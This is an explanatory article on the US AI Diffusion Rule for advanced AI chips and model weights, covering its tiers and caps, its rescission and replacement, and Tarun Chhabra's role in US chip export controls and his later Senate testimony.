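# Tarun Chhabra and the AI Diffusion Rule

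## What did the AI Diffusion Rule do, and why was it rescinded?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation that set worldwide licensing rules for advanced AI chips and for some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who has them run it. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026. Tarun Chhabra, who now heads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, ran technology and national security policy on President Biden's National Security Council in the years when these controls took shape.

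The rule was an export control, a legal requirement to get government permission before sending listed goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls on commercial technology with military uses. The National Security Council (NSC), based in the White House, coordinates security policy across departments. Its staff can press for a rule and settle disputes between agencies over it, but the NSC does not issue regulations.

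### From controls on China to a worldwide rule

In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses to sell chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, responded with modified chips that fell just outside the limits. In October 2023 BIS redrew the limits to cover those chips and extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries. It also began to require licenses for sales to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* dates this last change to November 2023.

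These measures left two problems open. One was diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. The other was where the biggest data centers would be built. Training and running large AI models takes enormous amounts of compute (computing power, mostly from advanced AI chips). If the data centers that supply it went wherever land and power were cheapest and subsidies most generous, the most capable models might end up outside the reach of the United States and its close allies. Yet the administration also wanted foreign customers to buy American technology. In its fact sheet, the White House said that the country should not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

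According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), government experts had concluded that more capable models would help malicious actors develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. They had also concluded that the same models could bring large economic and social benefits if vetted companies used them under secure conditions. The rule therefore tried to distinguish between buyers instead of refusing them all.

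### How the rule sorted buyers

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed or tightened that requirement depending on where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters. It sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and journalists soon called tiers.

The top tier held the United States and 18 close allies and partners. Ten of these were European Union members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The legal text, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), exempted buyers in those 18 from needing an individual license. The exemption did not cover a German subsidiary of an Indian company, for example. Buyers who qualified had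 to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced closed models. The White House nevertheless described sales to the 18 as free of restrictions.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would review license applications for these places under a presumption of denial. For China, this mostly continued the controls of 2022 and 2023, so the new restrictions fell mainly on other countries.

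The middle tier contained all the other countries, well over a hundred of them, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. The country caps applied only to this tier.

BIS set the caps in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800. The chip counts cited in public debate are the caps divided by about that number. A newer chip with twice the TPP would count twice as much toward a cap.

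| Route for chips going to a middle-tier country | Limit in the rule | Rough number of H100-class chips | Counts against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Individual license | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Individual license, after a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 | Yes |
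| National validated end user | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company and country | 40,000 rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total AI compute in any one country | Depends on the company | No |

The small-order exemption was narrower than it sounded. The White House spoke of "chip orders" of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the limit applies to the total a buyer's ultimate parent company receives from all sellers in a calendar year, so a company could not split a large purchase into small ones. *New BIS License Type C75*, a government notice to exporters, explains that the threshold was well below what is needed to train the most advanced models.

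A validated end user is a company that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips if it meets security conditions. Only companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get universal status, which covered data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries under a single approval. In return, a company could place no more than 25 percent of its total compute outside these 19 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

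National status was also open to companies from the middle tier, and it covered one country at a time, with an allowance that grew each quarter. The BIS text is not quite consistent on what the buyer's government had to do. Under one passage, Washington may seek assurances from that government before approval, while under another, companies from outside the allied group qualify only if the two governments have an arrangement.

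Both kinds of status came with heavy security requirements. Data centers had to meet the federal government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, pass a yearly outside audit, and have no windows in the server core. Staff with unescorted access had to be vetted for past work for the Chinese government or military. Applicants for national status also had to show how they could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet the most demanding of these requirements.

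The control on model weights was new. According to Hogan Lovells, it covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken 10^26 or more computing operations. Sending these weights to any other country required a license, and BIS would presume denial for recipients from outside the allied group. Companies from allied countries could store weights in most countries without a license if the facility met the security standards. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold was meant to rise as they improved, so that BIS would not control a closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one. People abroad could still use a controlled model over the internet, since the weights stay on the provider's machines.

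### One buyer, three orders

Suppose the rule is in force in 2026, and a cloud company headquartered in Warsaw wants H100-class chips for a data center in Poland.

If the company orders 1,500 chips, they total about 23.7 million TPP, which is under the yearly limit of 26.9 million, so it needs no license. It signs a certificate, the seller notifies BIS before shipping, and the order doesn't count against Poland's cap. The company could buy about 200 more chips that year under the exemption.

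An order of 20,000 chips comes to 316 million TPP, far too much for the exemption, so the seller applies for an individual license and attaches the purchase order. BIS presumes approval as long as Poland stays under its cap of 790 million TPP through the end of 2027. The order would use 40 percent of that cap. If other Polish buyers have already received licenses for more than about 30,000 chips, the order would exceed the cap, and BIS would review it under a policy of denial. An agreement between Poland and the United States could double the cap and cut the order's share to 20 percent. The buyer could also apply to become a national validated end user, and then the chips would not count toward the cap.

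The company cannot get a license for 150,000 chips, about 2.37 billion TPP, because the order exceeds even the doubled cap. It has to become a national validated end user instead. Its allowance would then be equivalent to about 120,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026 and about 170,000 in the second, so it could not install the full order before April. These chips would not count against Poland's cap. An American cloud company with universal status could also install the chips in Poland and rent them out, but 150,000 would fit within its 7 percent limit only if it owned the equivalent of more than 2.1 million.

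The largest order therefore does not count against the national cap, while an order less than a seventh its size uses 40 percent of the cap. The cap most constrained buyers that were too big for the exemption and had not taken on the security obligations, which gave them a strong reason to do so.

### The objections

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, the company's vice president for government affairs, called it "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Nvidia had an obvious commercial stake, but the rule's reach was new. Before January 2025 a seller could ship AI chips to Switzerland without a license, and the rule brought every large sale there under government control. The White House answered the charge of secrecy by pointing to ten months of discussions with industry, members of Congress from both parties and foreign governments.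 The practical argument for worldwide scope was that smugglers could switch to other countries if the license requirement covered only the known transit countries.

Partners objected to being ranked in tiers as much as to the caps. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although the EU is a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. On the day of the rule's release, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, publicly protested that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The administration replied that most orders would fall under the exemption and that any middle-tier government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. This addressed the caps but did little about the ranking. A NATO ally such as Poland would have had to negotiate for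 a doubled cap and would still have remained in the middle tier. Even the doubled cap was less than a third of what a single national validated end user could expect by 2027.

The complaint that the rule was too complex was also fair. It fills 41 dense pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and an exporter had to work out a customer's location, ultimate parent, yearly total and approval status before knowing which provision applied. The White House said the rule simplified matters because many small orders that had required a license would no longer need one. That was true for a university buying a few hundred chips in a country already under the 2023 controls, but not for a mid-sized cloud company in a country that had needed no licenses before. BIS put off the compliance date by four months to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it.

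The most influential objection in Washington was that caps would push buyers toward China. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued this in February 2025, citing 5G telecommunications, where Chinese suppliers had won much of the world market a decade earlier. Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the think tank RAND, replied that China could not fill the gap soon because controls on chipmaking equipment limited its production. The Trump administration's figures support Heim in the short run. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. That is fewer chips than the rule would have let one national validated end user accumulate by 2027. Smith's worry is harder to dismiss over a longer period, because caps also give foreign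 governments a reason to want a second supplier, and Chinese output will rise above its 2025 level.

### Rescission, in two steps

The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the requirements would have burdened companies, stifled American innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. It also told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* recounts. The same day, it issued guidance on Huawei chips and on the use of American chips to train AI models.

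Another reason was how President Trump wanted to use chips. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* reports that he sees them as leverage in talks with individual countries. Published caps leave little to bargain with. Trump was in the Gulf that week, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what the rule's basic cap allowed the country over three years.

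The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement but gave no timetable for the replacement, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The notice took eighteen months. In early 2026 the worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations but not enforced, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. The rule had also moved into this worldwide provision a November 2023 requirement on companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, and exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too. BIS had to clarify that it had not, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report.

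The first serious attempt to replace the rule failed quickly. On February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a draft titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review. The 129-page draft, which Axios reported was the bureau's sixth version, would have required US approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that Commerce was considering making foreign countries invest in American data centers or give security guarantees for exports of 200,000 chips or more. An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0", and a senior White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's views. Commerce withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason.

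BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and notes that the government "never enforced" it. The new rule removes the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), two parts survive: a license exception for companies that manufacture chips, and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

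The November rule replaces the AI Diffusion Rule's provisions on diversion but drops its attempt to influence where the world's compute is built. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be transit points, though buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Counting chips never covered Chinese companies that rent compute in foreign data centers without importing anything, so BIS now also requires a license for chips going to any data center that supplies such customers with more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may still change the terms. In its press release, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

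## What part did Tarun Chhabra play in making the rule?

Chhabra held the NSC's top technology post when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, so he was very probably involved in making it. The public evidence does not show exactly what he did. There is much better evidence of his role in the October 2022 controls on China, for which several colleagues credit him.

### From Georgetown to the White House

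Chhabra first worked on the NSC staff under President Obama, as director for strategic planning from 2015 to 2017. He then went to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he directed a project on international order and strategy. He was also a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019 to study how new technologies affect security.

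Chhabra joined President Biden's NSC in early 2021 as senior director for technology and national security, the title given in ICAS's *Tarun Chhabra*, a think tank profile from that April. He later became deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026). The date of the promotion is uncertain, but it was probably in 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tarun Chhabra*, a speaker page for a 2024 event, still gives his old title.

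Several colleagues entered government with him. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, names Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan and Jason Matheny from CSET, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at a congressional commission on AI. They had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition.

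### What Chhabra proposed in 2020

Before taking office, Chhabra co-wrote *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) with four others. The paper makes ten recommendations on AI and alliances. The third, "Exploit hardware chokepoints", is close to the equipment controls of October 2022, but none of the ten proposes anything like a worldwide licensing rule.

The argument started from China's dependence on foreign chips. China was spending more than $260 billion a year on imported chips, about one and a half times what it spent on imported oil, and it could not make the most advanced ones. Companies from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea owned nearly all the factories that could make them, and the most complex machines in those factories came largely from the Netherlands and Japan. If the governments concerned withheld the machines from China, it would probably have to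 keep buying its AI chips abroad. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could then agree on the terms of sale.

| | *Agile Alliances*, 2020 | China controls, from October 2022 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment for China | Restrict it, together with Japan and the Netherlands | Restrict it, at first without allies | No provision |
| Advanced AI chips for China | Sell them on terms agreed with Taiwan and South Korea | Require a license and normally refuse it | Continue to refuse |
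| Advanced AI chips for other countries | No limits proposed | Require licenses for dozens of countries, from 2023 | Require licenses everywhere, with exemptions and country caps |
| Computing for developing countries | Widen access through an allied infrastructure program | No provision | Exempt small orders and limit large ones |

The biggest change between 2020 and 2022 was the decision to stop selling China the chips. The 2020 plan needed those sales to continue, because ending them would leave little leverage over China. Chhabra later argued against relying on China's dependence. In a September 2025 interview, he challenged the host to name a sector where keeping China "addicted" to American technology had worked.

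Imbrie and colleagues also ranked allies, scoring 38 countries and jurisdictions on their capabilities and their compatibility with US interests. They picked six partners for each recommendation. For the hardware proposal these were Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands. Five years later the AI Diffusion Rule put Israel and Singapore in the middle tier. The 2020 ranking measured a country's place in the chip supply chain, while the rule sorted countries by whether large numbers of chips could safely go there.

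*Agile Alliances* proposed visa waivers or free movement for people working on AI from countries that accepted common rules on industrial espionage and technology transfer. Countries that broke the rules would lose those privileges. This was the paper's closest parallel to the AI Diffusion Rule's bargain with foreign governments, which doubled the chip cap for those that aligned their controls with Washington's.

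### How the NSC and BIS divide the work

The NSC staff bring together the departments with a stake in a major export rule, chiefly Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and try to get them to agree on its aims and limits. BIS works out the technical thresholds and drafts the text. Disputes that officials cannot settle go up to cabinet secretaries and the national security advisor, who heads the NSC staff, and ultimately to the president. Once a rule is in force, the White House stays out of investigations into particular companies, as Buchanan explained in *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

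The 2023 revision of the China controls shows how much power the other departments and the White House had. Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China something "basically equivalent" to the A800, one of the company's modified chips, a person familiar with the debate told The Wire China. The other three departments and the White House rejected the idea, and BIS, which is part of Commerce, published a rule that banned the A800.

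Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, described this way of working in a CSIS interview, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, on January 14, 2025, the day after the AI Diffusion Rule came out. He said he had spent far more time in the White House Situation Room than he expected. He also described a Sunday afternoon phone call with Raimondo and Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, about the fine detail of a rule's thresholds, and said he wondered whether Sullivan should be doing something else.

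BIS relied on outsiders for some of the engineering. Estevez admitted that hardly anyone on his team had made a semiconductor and that the 2022 rule had set its threshold in the wrong place. BIS corrected the threshold after talking to chip companies, AI developers and engineers in Commerce's chip subsidy office.

### Chhabra's account of the job

Much of what Chhabra said about his NSC work in ChinaTalk's September 2025 interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, was about getting other people to act. He argued that someone in the government has to think about technology competition with China every day, because trade and diplomatic relations have their own advocates. He said that having nobody represent the technology interest "at the table" has a real impact. He may also have meant this as a criticism of the Trump administration, which had closed the NSC's technology directorate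 earlier that year.

Chhabra had found "over and over again" that it helped for the United States to act before its allies, because a presidential decision showed them that the country was serious. He also thought the White House had to lead the talks. An allied commerce ministry may worry about lost sales and Chinese retaliation while the defense ministry worries about military risk, and it usually takes the head of government's office to bring them together. He said that Japan, South Korea, India and Australia were all improving this kind of coordination, and that some governments had consulted the Biden administration about setting up new offices for it.

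The equipment controls partly support him. The United States had been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for months when it went ahead alone in October 2022. Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in Washington in January 2023, and by the end of that month both countries had agreed to adopt controls of their own. But their controls remained narrower than the American ones, and many analysts told The Wire China that the two countries had joined reluctantly. The administration moved first again with the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had only a week left in office to win over the governments that objected.

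Asked about the slow rollout of the controls, Chhabra conceded that the Biden administration could have done "more, faster". He attributed the pace to balancing industry and security interests, and credited Matt Pottinger, who worked at the NSC in Trump's first term, with starting the effort. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*, a preview of his December 2025 Senate testimony, also reports his view that the administration did too little to keep the American lead. These criticisms concern the speed and strength of the administration's actions and don't show whether he thought a worldwide rule was the right answer.

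### Who shaped the January 2025 rule

Chhabra's part in the October 2022 controls is documented. Buchanan told CSIS at the December 2024 event that he, Chhabra and McGuire were among those whose thinking about AI and computing power led to the controls. He credited Sullivan and Biden with listening to "a bunch of tech folks" before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was "a key architect" of the policy who got the departments to cooperate. Their account is reported rather than documented because they are unnamed, but it agrees with what Buchanan said on the record.

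This evidence does not necessarily apply to the AI Diffusion Rule. Biden had told his staff to keep the China controls narrow, while the 2025 rule covered the whole world. The Wire China traces the rule to fears of diversion through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, a problem that barely featured in the plans of 2020 and 2021.

BIS's role in the 2025 rule is documented. Estevez called it "our rule" and said BIS had designed it so that normal business could continue. Explaining why it came out so late, he said that a new team can lose months getting oriented before it can issue anything, and that the 120-day delay would give the Trump administration time to make changes.

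Raimondo and Sullivan presented the rule to reporters on the Sunday before its release (Defense One, 2025), and Fortune (2025) quoted both of them arguing for it. These reports document their public responsibility for the rule, and the Sunday phone call that Estevez described makes it fairly safe to infer that they also worked on its details.

The Wire China names only one person who worked on the rule, Michael Horowitz, then a Defense Department official. He said the rule had to trade off the risk of diversion against the risk of leaving a market open to Chinese companies.

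Buchanan's part is inferred from his own words. By late 2024 he had left the NSC to become the White House special advisor for AI, in the chief of staff's office. Five weeks before the rule came out, he said that "we are trying to build a policy" that would allow some data centers abroad while keeping large numbers of chips away from the Chinese military. He added that the government would want to know where chips were going and who was using them, and would probably have views on how many. The policy he described closely resembles the rule. Combs (2025) reports in *'Nvidia has done just fine'* that Buchanan defended the rule at a conference in April 2025.

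Buchanan's reputation as "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions is weaker evidence. The phrase comes from Semafor, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) quotes it in a passage about restricting exports to China. It then says that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which fits the AI Diffusion Rule but not the China controls, so a reader could easily conclude that the phrase refers to the rescinded rule.

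Aspen Security Forum's biography *Tarun Chhabra* makes the broadest claim about Chhabra, that he "led the development of US policy on export controls", though speakers usually supply their own conference biographies. It dates his NSC work from 2021 to 2025, a period that includes the AI Diffusion Rule, but does not mention the rule. In the ChinaTalk interview, Chhabra listed export controls among the measures that had won bipartisan support, but he did not name this rule either, and it would have been a poor example of such support.

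These accounts contain no direct evidence that Chhabra worked on the AI Diffusion Rule. His position, the NSC's usual role in chip rules and the White House's prominent part in the launch suggest that his directorate helped coordinate it. They do not show that he designed or favored the tiers or the country caps. Part of a coordinator's job is to get departments to accept a compromise, even if the coordinator would have chosen a different policy.

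## How has Chhabra argued for chip controls since the rescission?

Since May 2025 Chhabra has defended the controls on China in detail, but he does not appear to have publicly defended the AI Diffusion Rule by name. His two fullest statements are a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview and his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Both argue for denying China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, but neither mentions the rule, its tiers or its country caps.

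Chhabra often speaks of "diffusion", but he is referring to the spread of American AI around the world, which he wants to encourage, and not to the AI Diffusion Rule. His employer, Anthropic, did support the rule by name in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a company statement published two weeks before the rescission.

In his Senate testimony, Chhabra praised the October 2022 controls, which he said had "meaningfully constrained" Chinese AI development, then discussed the choices facing the Trump administration without mentioning the January 2025 diffusion rule. He was asking for help from the administration that had rescinded the rule, which would be reason enough to leave it out, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought of it.

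### The argument for controls

Chhabra divides the competition with China into three contests. The frontier contest is about who builds the most capable models, and the diffusion contest is about whose models, chips and data centers the rest of the world uses. The adoption contest is about how quickly companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies put AI to use. He warned the senators that America could pull far ahead at the frontier and still lose its advantage by adopting AI too slowly.

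Building frontier models takes energy, talent and compute, and Chhabra argued that China clearly lags only in compute. In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity, over ten times as much as the United States, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. But he said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American-designed chips probably outnumbered Chinese ones a hundred to one.

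The quantity figure is rough. Chhabra's footnote cites 2025 congressional testimony by Kessler of BIS and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Given Kessler's ceiling of 200,000 Huawei chips for that year, a hundredfold gap in the number of chips would imply about 20 million American-designed ones, a very high number. A hundredfold gap in total computing power would require only about 5 million, because each American chip is more powerful. Chhabra also noted that China's chip imports exceeded $400 billion in 2024, but that total covers every kind of chip, including those in cars, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

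Chhabra's argument depends on timing because he does not expect the American hardware lead to last. He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic still expected "transformative capabilities over the next three years", and that even a 60 or 70 percent chance of that should change American strategy. If he is right, keeping China behind until about 2028 could be very valuable even if it catches up on chips later. If progress is slower, China may have enough chips of its own by the time they matter most, and the United States will have given up sales for little benefit.

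He also rejected "n minus 2", the idea of selling rivals technology that is two generations behind the best. According to Chhabra, the idea became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States no longer faced a major adversary. During the Cold War, Western governments had not aimed to give the Soviets technology that close to the best.

Chhabra also wants other countries to use American models, running on American chips in American data centers. He told the senators that selling chips to Chinese data centers abroad would give Chinese companies time to fix their weaknesses while they won foreign customers. He cited 5G telecommunications, where he thinks foreign suppliers filled the gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies were strong enough to crowd them out. Brad Smith of Microsoft had drawn a different lesson from 5G when he attacked the AI Diffusion Rule.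 He argued that restricting sales leaves markets to Chinese suppliers.

| Chhabra's claim | Does it support controls on China? | Does it support caps on other countries? |
|---|---|---|
| China clearly lags only in compute | Yes | Only if chips sold elsewhere end up serving China |
| Transformative AI is likely within a few years | Yes, because even a temporary lead matters | Only if chips sold elsewhere end up serving China |
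| American chips should not fill Chinese-owned data centers | Yes, and on Chinese companies abroad | No, restricting Chinese buyers is enough |
| American AI should spread as widely as possible | Partly, because controls weaken Chinese competitors | Mostly not, because caps limit sales to potential partners |

Restrictions on Chinese buyers abroad did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule. They began in November 2023 and stayed in force when BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

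Justifying worldwide caps requires a further premise, such as the rule's concerns about chip diversion and the location of the largest data centers. Chhabra's call for American data centers fits part of the rule, which let approved American cloud companies build abroad outside the caps. But his argument doesn't establish how many chips a Polish or Indian company should be able to buy.

### What he asked the Senate to do

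Chhabra welcomed the Trump administration's refusal to sell China Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced generation. He urged it to also withhold the slightly older H200 and comparable chips from other manufacturers. If AI kept advancing at its current pace, he said, relaxing these controls would come to look like "strategic folly" on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

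Chhabra called chipmaking equipment the most durable source of leverage. A country can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a full set of machines allows years of production and is exceptionally hard to copy. He wanted allied controls to match American ones and to cover all of China, because controls limited to particular factories leave others free to buy. He also wanted to cut off components and servicing for machines that Chinese factories already own, and to bar American chip factories from using Chinese tools.

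Chhabra also asked Congress and the administration to deal with remote access, meaning compute Chinese companies rent abroad and American models they use over the internet. He suggested restricting access to frontier models across the industry for companies headquartered in China, as Anthropic had already done with its own models. BIS's November 2026 rule did part of this by requiring data centers to check who owns their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The House has also passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). There is no evidence that Chhabra's testimony influenced either measure.

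His final proposal was a set of voluntary standards for "trusted AI", agreed with allies. He modeled it partly on the Clean Network, a campaign in President Trump's first term to keep untrusted Chinese suppliers out of telecommunications networks. Developers would test models before release and publish system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results. Chhabra said that leading Chinese labs do not usually publish this information, and he expected the standards to make allied customers prefer American models. The proposal would serve both safety and American sales, and Anthropic would be among the companies to benefit.

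None of these recommendations would limit how much compute a friendly country could buy.

### Criticism of his own administration

Chhabra told the senators that the Biden administration's actions had not been "decisive or rapid enough" to maintain and extend the American lead. He was one of the responsible officials during the period he criticized. He spoke for Anthropic, saying "we believe", and did not say which decisions he had opposed or which arguments he had lost.

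Chhabra's one detailed example is chipmaking equipment. He called the administration's work with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan a "watershed", but said it had moved too slowly to prevent China from stockpiling machines. He had made a similar point earlier to ChinaTalk, saying officials could have done more, faster. This criticism is consistent with his part in the 2022 controls, since an official can help build a policy and still think it came too late.

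The criticism is harder to connect to the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was broad and came very late, so someone who favored it might complain that the administration was slow. But someone who thought the administration should have concentrated on equipment could make the same complaint.

### Would China have replaced American chips anyway?

A common objection is that controls speed up indigenization, China's effort to replace foreign chips and equipment with its own. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its orders help Huawei improve. On this view, continued sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the broader argument that America benefits when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony for a Senate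 hearing on December 3, 2026.

Chhabra answers that Beijing decided years ago to replace American technology with its own. He told ChinaTalk that the first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei had made it risky for China to depend on American technology, and that there was now "next to no likelihood that we can stop the indigenization train". In his account, China's approach is to "buy it until you can make it", then push out the American supplier and use subsidies to take over that supplier's foreign markets.

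He also agreed with his host that Nvidia's software does not lock customers in. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips and Google uses its own, and both companies switched for commercial reasons. Chhabra thought a determined government could probably switch too. If so, selling chips to China would create less loyalty than supporters of sales hope, but Chinese developers could also move more easily to Huawei chips once enough are available.

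These points show that indigenization began before October 2022, but controls may still have sped it up. Chip controls increase demand for Chinese chips while equipment controls limit how many Chinese factories can make, and the policy delays China only if the second effect is larger. Chhabra's argument that it is larger rests on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it is barred from selling them to China. Without them, Chhabra said, Chinese factories struggle to produce advanced chips in large numbers.

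### What happened when Washington allowed H200 sales

Within a week of Chhabra's Senate testimony, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Huang had lobbied for the change for months, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case. Under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Chinese orders may not take factory capacity from American customers, and buyers must keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

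On July 14, 2026, Kessler told Congress that chip exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Three people told The Information that he had pressed BIS staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

By then Beijing was also holding back sales. In August, Chinese authorities approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, Reuters reported. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

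Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to ship more. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Chhabra was wrong to say that China would take American chips "while they can". Beijing turned most of them away even though Chinese companies needed more compute, so the sales he had warned against gave China much less computing power than the licenses allowed. His larger claim held up better, because permission to buy did not stop Beijing from favoring Chinese suppliers. Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing had already learned from three years of controls not to rely on American chips, and that steady sales since 2022 might have led to a different policy. One year of restricted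 trade is too little evidence to tell whether they are right.

The requirement to keep most of the chips outside the mainland creates another problem for Chhabra's position. If ByteDance and Tencent install them in their own data centers abroad, they will be using American chips to compete for foreign customers, which he had told the Senate to prevent.

### Smuggling and efficient models

Another objection is that chips reach China despite the controls. The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers. Johnson writes that its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he now recognized that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The committee's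 chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying that national security had been "jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

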